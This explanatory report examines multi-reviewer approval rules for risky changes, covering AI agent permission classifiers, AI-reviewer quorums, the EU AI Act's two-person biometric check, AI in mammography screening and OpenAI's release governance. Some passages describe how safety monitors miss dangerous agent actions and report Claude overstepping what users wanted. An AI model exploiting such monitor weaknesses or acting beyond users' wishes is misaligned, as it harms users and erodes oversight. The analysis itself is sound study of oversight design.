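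Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common bad changes are and how much harm they do. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad, moving from two of three approvals to three of three stops about five more bad changes, but also about 231 more good ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if a bad change does at least 48 times as much damage as the loss of a good one. A bad change to the wording of a refund email wouldn't do that much damage, but one that lets the agent export customer records might.

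A rule that requires unanimous approval, such as one that needs several states to agree, blocks repairs as readily as mistakes. If a change would close a leak, each refusal leaves the leak open longer.

The formula also holds only if each proposal gets one vote. People tire of resubmitting a rejected idea, but an agent can rephrase it and try again within seconds. If two reviewers must both approve, a bad change has a 4% chance of passing on each attempt, but about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if the reviewers judge each one afresh. The limit on blocked actions in auto mode guards against this, as does a rule that shows reviewers every earlier rejection of a similar request.

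### Shared errors and ways round the vote

Independence does most of the work in that table. To see how much, suppose that with probability c all the reviewers share one judgement, perhaps because they read the same summary, and that otherwise they judge independently. If all k must approve, a bad change passes with probability

$$cp + (1-c)p^{k}$$

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, two reviewers pass a bad change 12% of the time and three pass it 10.4% of the time. Adding more reviewers never brings the rate below 10%, because the first term, cp, does not depend on the number of reviewers. Halving c lowers the rate to 8% with only two reviewers. An organisation with two reviewers and money for improvements may therefore do better to give one of them a separate source of information than to hire a third. Even with a small shared component of c = 0.1, three reviewers pass 2.7% of bad changes, more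 than three times the rate in the table.

An override adds a term that the reviewers can't affect at all. If a bad change bypasses review with probability b, and the quorum passes it with probability q when it does go to review, the total is

$$b + (1-b)q$$

With b = 0.05, even the three-of-three rule lets 5.8% of bad changes through. Two reviewers who can't be bypassed let 4% through and hold up fewer good changes. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed review, so the quality of xAI's reviewers made no difference.

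Anthropic's figures suggest that b can be large. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules covered programs that can run arbitrary code, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as approving everything. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, b would be at least 0.25, and even a perfect reviewer could not bring the total below 25%. Tedious review makes people approve carelessly and also gives them a reason to switch it off.

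### Do AI reviewers make independent mistakes?

Language models are attractive reviewers because they are fast and don't get bored. But copies of one model share their training, so they may miss the same problems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by He and Yu, tests this with invented scenarios in which an agent proposes a change to a company's computing infrastructure. The test set contained 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, and the models judged each change five times.

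| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| The model that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Different models in specialist roles, some with vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The same mixed group without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| A quorum with generic instead of specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

A quorum of several copies of one model did no better than an agent that reviewed its own proposal. The comparison is imperfect because the copies were all of a small, fast model, whereas the self-reviewer used whichever model had written the proposal. He and Yu provide stronger evidence with a simulation, which estimated that the quorum would approve 4.9% of unsafe changes if its members' errors were independent and 21.0% if the errors were perfectly correlated. The measured rate was also 21.0%, so the copies behaved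 like a single reviewer.

The mixed group did far better, but in the same simulation its rate of unsafe approvals still rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 8.4% with perfectly correlated ones. Vetoes cut unsafe approvals from 3.7% to 0.3% and raised mistaken refusals by only half a percentage point. This is a much better trade-off than with the veto in the earlier table, probably because He and Yu gave vetoes only to the specialists most relevant to a change, and counted a veto only when the specialist's confidence was high.

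The 0.3% figure is about two approvals in 600 trials. Because He and Yu built the scenarios from templates, labelled them and designed the system under test, a company that adopted the scheme should expect a higher rate. The contrast between copies and a mixed group is more likely to hold up than either number, and other evidence supports it.

In Yorke's experiment, each of the eight GPT-4o setups disagreed with the human coders on roughly 30% of questions. If those disagreements had been independent, all eight setups would have disagreed with the coders on fewer than one of the 1,199 questions with complete results. Instead, all eight gave the same label, and a different one from the human coders, on 191 questions. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the human one about a fifth of the time. The human coder's choice may be debatable on some of the 191, and sorting questions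 by topic is a different job from approving risky actions. But the setups differed in their instructions, their examples and whether the model reasoned before answering, which a company would probably also vary if it wanted several reviewers from a single model.

A rough check using Anthropic's experiment with the testers suggests that pairing a person with a model adds little safety. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those, so a rule requiring both to approve would have let 110 through. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the ones the classifier missed. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the hope that tired humans will catch what the classifier misses.

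In its first published evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it counted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared work.

Anthropic's classifier applies a two-of-two rule to refusals, blocking an action only if both of its stages flag it. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. As a precaution against shared error, Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations from the record before the classifier reads it, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

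Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the users and their tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

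### Why a second reviewer may check less

The formulas treat p as a fixed property of each reviewer, but it probably depends on what reviewers believe about everyone else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks drafts and stops when further checking would cost more time than it saves. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, D the minutes lost if an error slips through, and R the minutes needed to repair one. Checking then pays only while the share of faulty drafts is above

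$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{D - R}$$

With κ = 5, D = 600 and R = 10, this threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the first reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, which lowers the faulty share to 0.85%. A second reviewer who has the same costs and knows that the first has done the job properly has no reason to check anything, so a second signature can become a formality even when nobody is lazy. The model leaves out pride, professional duty and fear of blame, all of which make people check more than it predicts.

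Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This was a single model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result may not carry over to people. But it suggests that an owner who tells the reviewers that a change is routine, or that a colleague has already approved it, can raise p for all of them at once. An organisation could measure p as Anthropic did, by occasionally slipping in a harmless proposal that looks dangerous.

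### Ronin and Bybit

Cryptocurrency firms have used quorums for years to protect large sums, but a quorum can fail even when the software counts the votes correctly. Ronin, a network that moved money for an online game, required signatures from several separate keys before it released funds. In 2022 attackers obtained enough keys to approve their own withdrawals. They got most of those keys by breaking into a single company that controlled them.

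The formula for k out of n treats each key as having a different holder. Under a three-of-five rule with five separate holders, if attackers have a 5% chance of breaking into any one holder, they collect three keys about 0.12% of the time. If one company holds two of the five keys, the chance rises to about 0.7%, and if it holds three, to 5%, the same as with no quorum. The protection depends on how many separate people or organisations an attacker has to compromise, which an organisation can find out by listing who holds each key and who could order them to use it.

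When the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was robbed in 2025, the proper signers approved the transaction. Attackers had tampered with what the signers saw, so they believed they were approving a routine transfer when they were handing over control of the funds. This is the shared error in the formula above, with both c and p close to 1. He and Yu's software ties each vote to an exact proposal, which stops anyone from swapping the proposal after the vote, but it would not protect reviewers whose screens misrepresented the proposal when they voted. More signers looking at the same display would probably have approved too, but a signer who decoded the transaction on a separate device could have refused it.

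## The EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match

Ronin and Bybit chose their own approval rules, but the European Union's AI Act imposes one by law. At least two people must separately confirm a match from certain face-recognition and other biometric systems before an organisation acts on it. That is a quorum of two out of two. How much it protects someone from a false match depends largely on the meaning of "separately", which the Act does not define.

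### What the provider builds and the deployer organises

The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, if a football stadium buys face-recognition software to look for banned supporters, the firm that sells the software is the provider and the stadium is the deployer.

In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider enable oversight of a high-risk system by building measures into the product, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

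As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff as it likes. Neither article specifies who should choose the overseers, so the stadium manager who bought the software could appoint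 them, supervise them and set their pay.

### The two-person rule, phrase by phrase

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing features such as the face with a database. The deployer may take "no action or decision" on the basis of a match until two people have confirmed it. "Action" covers small steps as well as final decisions, so a guard who walks over to question a spectator because of a match is probably already acting on it. The rule contains no emergency override. A single person can dismiss a match without anyone's agreement.

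"Separately verified and confirmed" requires each person to check the match (verify it) and agree that it is right (confirm it), so somebody who clicks "confirm" without looking at the photographs has not complied. "Separately" is harder to interpret. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, quotes the rule from the Commission's 2021 draft, which lacked the word, so lawmakers presumably added it for a reason. On a weak reading, each person must do their own check, which rules out two colleagues looking at one screen and clicking once. On a strong reading, each must reach an answer without knowing the other's.

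Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, tends to support the weak reading. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to automatically log the separate verifications. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, and because the wording is only "could be", a regulator could still require more.

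"At least two natural persons" means two or more human beings, so a second algorithm does not count. According to the recital, they may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. An operator and a colleague would therefore satisfy the rule, even if both report to the manager who wants the bans enforced.

Article 14(5) doesn't specify what happens when the two people disagree. If the stadium may ask a third person after one refusal, the rule becomes two of three instead of two of two. In the earlier table of approval rules, that change raises the share of bad cases that get through from 4% to 10.4%. The stadium can avoid this by treating the first refusal as final.

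The phrase "the necessary competence, training and authority" sets no particular standard. Laux complained that the draft did not specify which qualifications overseers need, and the final Articles 14 and 26 don't either. Authority most naturally means that a person can reject a match and that the rejection holds, so a trainee whose supervisor reopens every case the trainee rejects lacks authority. Of the five conditions for meaningful oversight, the phrase covers competence and the power to stop but not time. It does not require independence either, apart from whatever "separately" adds.

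### Police, borders and the start date

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though a false match by police can get someone locked up, while a stadium would still have to comply.

Police still have duties under Article 26 when they search recorded images for a particular suspect. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Police must document each use in the case file, and they may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's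 output. A judge is much more independent than a colleague, but the judge authorises the use of the system and need not check whether the face it returns belongs to the right person.

The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it that summer through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new date for remote biometric identification and the other uses on the Act's main high-risk list is 2 December 2027, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. Regulators have therefore had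 no chance to enforce either reading of "separately".

### When the second person has seen the first answer

Suppose the stadium's system flags a spectator as a banned supporter. The operator compares the camera image with the stored photograph and clicks "same person". The case then appears on a colleague's screen with both pictures and the operator's answer. The colleague clicks "same person" too, and a guard turns the spectator away.

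On the weak reading, the stadium has complied if both employees have the necessary training and authority, because two people looked at the match, each recorded a confirmation, and the recital allows one of them to be the operator. On the strong reading, the stadium has broken the rule because the colleague knew what the operator had decided. The recital makes the weak reading easier to defend.

Whether the second person judges independently affects how many innocent people are turned away. Suppose that over a season the system wrongly flags 1,000 spectators and the operator wrongly confirms 200 of them. A colleague who judges the pictures without seeing the operator's answer, and who makes independent mistakes at the same rate, would wrongly confirm 40 of those 200. If the colleague sees the answer and therefore goes along with 90% of the operator's mistakes, the stadium turns away 180 innocent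 people. In both cases, the log shows two names and two confirmations for each person turned away.

These figures are invented, but breast screening provides real measurements of what a second reader adds. The figures also overstate how much a colleague who works without the operator's answer would help. Both employees look at the same frame from the same camera, so a close lookalike may fool them both. If they share one judgement half the time, the formula for shared error gives 120 people wrongly turned away instead of 40. The colleague could reduce that number by checking something the operator did not use, such as a second camera angle or the name on the ticket.

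Article 14(5) works through measures that the provider builds or specifies, so a provider could, with almost no effort, write software that hides the operator's answer until the colleague has given theirs. The stadium could then test both employees with planted mismatches, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

The Detroit Police Department arrested a Black man because its face-recognition system had matched him to a suspect. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls the match "clearly incorrect" and the arrest the first known in the United States to result from faulty facial recognition. People decided whether to act on the match, and the department later disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative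 work. Representatives of the three companies that produced the system also blamed its users.

Green relies on press reports and does not record who compared the photographs or how, but the case is still a useful test of the European rule. A national law might have exempted the police from the rule. If not, the detective and the commanding officer could have supplied the two confirmations, since the rule allows both people to come from the same organisation. On the weak reading, the officer could have confirmed the match after a quick look at the photographs, already knowing the detective's conclusion. The strong reading would have protected the man better, because somebody who compared the faces without knowing that conclusion might well have rejected the match if it was as plainly wrong as Green maintains.

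The quality of the system limits what any reviewer can achieve. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If 96 of every 100 matches are false, and each reviewer confirms 20% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones, about 19 false matches and 4 true ones would remain after the first review. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would leave about 3.8 false matches and 3.2 true ones, so more than half of the matches both confirmed would still be wrong. For 90% of them to be right, each reviewer would have to confirm only about 6% of the false matches.

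Real reviewers may fall well short of that. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that almost all the evidence is against these policies.

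People are poor at telling good automated advice from bad, and they both follow bad advice and reject good advice. American judges, for instance, often detain defendants whom a risk-scoring tool would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, so Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of the bias may not prevent it. Green attributes the problem to agencies buying a system because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

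There are exceptions. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green also points to promising remedies, such as making people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The strong reading of "separately" is similar, but it hides a colleague's answer instead of the machine's.

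Green's second argument is that oversight rules do damage by making flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

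Oversight rules also shift blame onto the overseers. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, but Green holds the police chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use an inaccurate system in the city. Article 14(5) could have the same effect, because a deployer can blame the two people named in the log.

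Green shows that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend these tools, but does not show that they would have abandoned the tools without it. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the tool. Green adds that even perfect oversight would be harmful in some cases, because accurate face recognition would make police surveillance harder to oppose. That argument holds only for readers who share Green's view that the police should not use the technology at all. The evidence that reviewers perform poorly does not depend on that view.

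Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show in experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. Under this scheme, a police force would have to measure how many false matches its second reviewer catches before it used matches to make arrests.

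### Laux's reply: design for overseers who fail

Laux accepts that overseers often fail, although he considers the evidence on their biases less settled than Green does. He proposes building distrust of overseers into the design of oversight, as democracies do with officials. For example, a jury has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt. Laux argues that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and he offers six principles meant to guard against both.

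| Laux's principle | What it asks for | Does Article 14(5) meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the overseers can do the job | Partly: it requires competence but no test |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of outside auditors | No: it does not deal with auditors |
| Collective decisions | More than one person decides | Yes, though weakly if the second person sees the first answer |
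| Limited competence of institutions | Limits on the power of any one oversight body | No: one organisation can supply both people |
| Justiciability and accountability | A way for people to challenge decisions and hold overseers liable | No, although logs can show who confirmed a match |
| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works and performs | No: the logs need not be public |

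The second and fourth principles concern people who review decisions afterwards, such as auditors, so it would be unfair to expect much of Article 14(5) there. Other parts of the Act help with the last two principles. For example, Article 26 requires many deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and requires police forces to submit annual reports on their use of biometric identification.

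Laux notes that the draft gave no reason why biometric matches need two overseers. The recital in the final Act mentions the serious consequences of an incorrect match, which explains why these systems need extra protection but not why a second person would provide it. Laux suggests that the rule makes most sense as a guard against bad incentives, since two people are harder to corrupt than one. If its purpose is better judgement, he argues, the law should add a third person, because a group of two is almost always too small to gain much from pooling opinions.

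That criticism is too strong for this rule. Under Article 14(5), the two people don't need to form a majority, because the deployer may not act if they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the second person sharply reduces wrongful confirmations. A third person who could settle disagreements would recover some true matches but also let more false ones through, which is a bad tradeoff when the result may be an arrest.

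Laux agrees with Green that overseers should have to prove themselves in tests, but thinks tests work better for some goals than others. It is easier to count injuries, or false matches that a reviewer missed, than to show that overseers protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is. Two-person confirmation is one of the easier things to test, since a tester can know whether two photographs show the same person.

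Laux answers less well the charge that oversight makes bad systems respectable. His principles are meant to earn public trust in AI, and Green objects that such trust lets agencies avoid asking whether they should use a system at all. Laux wants trust only where the oversight works, and transparency about reviewers' performance would help the public judge that. But Article 14(5) does not require anyone to publish, or even calculate, how often the second person declines to confirm a match.

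## Breast screening: two human readers compared with one reader and AI

Breast screening also relies on two people checking the same image, and researchers have measured what happens when software does much of the second person's work. They can do this because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. If a woman gets the all-clear and then develops a tumour, a cancer registry records it, whereas no register exists of innocent spectators turned away from a stadium.

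### How double reading works

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Germany does this. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The woman returns for more tests only if they still find the images suspicious.

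Under the EU rule for biometric matches, one person's doubt is enough to stop any action. In breast screening, a woman gets the all-clear without discussion only if both readers agree, so one reader's suspicion keeps her case open. Each rule guards against the more harmful mistake. In screening, the conference then removes many of the false alarms that a single suspicious reader would cause.

Double reading still misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the others were probably invisible on the images or had not yet developed, so a second radiologist looking at the same four images could not have found them, however careful and independent.

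### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on replacing the second reader comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Most were aged 40 to 74 and attending routine screening, though the trial also included women up to 80 with a history of breast cancer. Only 172 women opted out.

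In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain what the score decided:

- One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
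- For roughly the top 1%, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on. A single reader could still refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. These meetings took place for 3.8% of examinations in the AI group and 3.7% in the comparison group.

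The table combines Hernström and colleagues' results for the full trial with the later follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

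| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

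Radiologists using AI therefore found 76 more cancers with almost the same number of false positives and little more than half the reading.

The result for interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggested. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded narrowly, since the top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reported a rate about 12% lower with AI, but the difference is between roughly 82 women with AI and 93 without, which could easily be chance.

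Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% (95% interval 68.9–78.3) to 80.5% (76.4–84.2). This is clearer evidence of better detection, but some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found nine more intermediate-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

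MASAI both removed the second radiologist from most examinations and gave the remaining one an AI-generated risk score and marks on the images. The results support the two changes together, but they don't show that one radiologist without AI is as good as two, or that AI can work alone. Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

The radiologists often disagreed with the program, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the top-scoring group despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all worked in one Swedish region with one make of mammography machine, so other screening programmes might get different results.

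### PRAIM and the direct replacement of a reader

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use Vara's AI software. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one reader had used the software. PRAIM therefore tested whether AI helps two human readers, and can't show directly whether one of them is unnecessary.

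After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used Vara's software for examinations it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4). The researchers checked their method in several ways, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Vara is among the authors' affiliations.

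PRAIM is more useful for showing how people and software corrected each other. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software considered highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. The researchers don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

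ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested replacing one radiologist with AI more directly, by comparing different combinations of readers on the same examinations. AI and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A British trial is now testing a similar replacement on about 700,000 women (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

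### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

A single reader who relies on AI may follow it into a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

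| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table does not show their accuracy without a suggestion, so the gap between their accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. No patient's care depended on the answers.

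A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 used a real commercial program. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on cancers the program had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged, the readers gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. The study was small, but it suggests that AI can mislead readers more by missing a cancer than by flagging a healthy woman.

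Experience may protect people better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

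Colleagues can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. This strengthens the case for hiding the first person's answer from the second in the EU's two-person check.

These experiments don't contradict MASAI, because they contained far more AI errors than real screening does. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 British examinations, whereas fewer than 8 in every 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group had a known cancer at all. Suppose an AI system misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and relying on it cuts a reader's detection of those 100 from 71% to 39%. The reader then misses 32 cancers they would have found alone, but still finds more overall if the AI helps them find more than 32 extra among the other 900. MASAI's results reflect both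 effects. With a less accurate AI system, the cancers lost could outnumber the extra ones found.

### Why safety-layer changes are different

Screening programmes have good grounds for replacing the second human reader on low-risk examinations, provided they keep two readers for high-risk ones and continue to count missed cancers. They need to keep counting because software updates can change the AI's performance. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of one AI model on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A later update might reduce performance.

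Refunds at the refund company resemble mammograms in that there are many of them, they look alike, and a later audit can establish which were wrong. The company could therefore randomly send some refunds to two people and others to one person with AI, then compare the losses. It could not run a similar trial on changes to the agent's safety layer.

One obstacle is the small number of cases. MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. The refund company might consider 200 changes a year, of which 10 are bad. A reviewer who misses a quarter of all bad changes would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten, so catching them all in one year would be only weak evidence that the reviewer is good. A good average would also be less reassuring than in screening, because a bad change to the agent's instructions can affect every customer at once, while a missed cancer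 harms one patient.

The company would also struggle to find out which of the reviewers' decisions were right. A change they refuse never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. If they approve a bad one, the damage may appear months later, after several other changes. Grok's antisemitic posts were public within hours, but xAI's engineers had to run tests to find the lines they blamed.

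Reliable outcomes also made MASAI's risk scores safe to use. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Lijo's experiment suggests that a manager's "low risk" label can also make reviewers check less, but the manager doesn't have 100,000 past cases to show that the label is accurate.

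The biggest difference from breast screening is that someone may want the risk score to be wrong. In screening, neither radiologist benefits from missing a tumour, and the tumour's appearance doesn't depend on how it is scored. The refund manager may have a sales target that a higher refund cap would help to meet, and can describe the change so that it looks routine. The risk score would then be least reliable on the proposals that most need a second look.

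AI can catch some of the honest mistakes a second reviewer would catch, especially if its errors differ from the first reviewer's, as the formula for shared error implies. But a second reviewer at the refund company also has to be able to refuse the manager. If the manager can adjust the AI reviewer's threshold or switch it off, replacing a colleague with it leaves one fewer person who can refuse.

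## OpenAI: who can stop a model release

OpenAI's reviewers can advise against releasing a model, but the chief executive can release it anyway. A board committee can halt a release even if the chief executive objects, though there is no public record of it ever doing so. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training runs and shelved a finished model, and management appears to have made each decision.

### The chain of decision

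OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for releasing models that could help to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

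Staff test each new model and report its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may ask for deeper tests or an outside expert's opinion. If the model needs safeguards, a second report describes how it could still cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates.

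| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards | Advise | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive or a delegate | The company's board | The group's recommendation and its reasons | Decide on release and accept the remaining risk | The board, or the Safety and Security Committee |
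| Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Management's briefings and any reports it demands | Review decisions and halt a release | Nobody in management, though the Foundation's board could replace its members |

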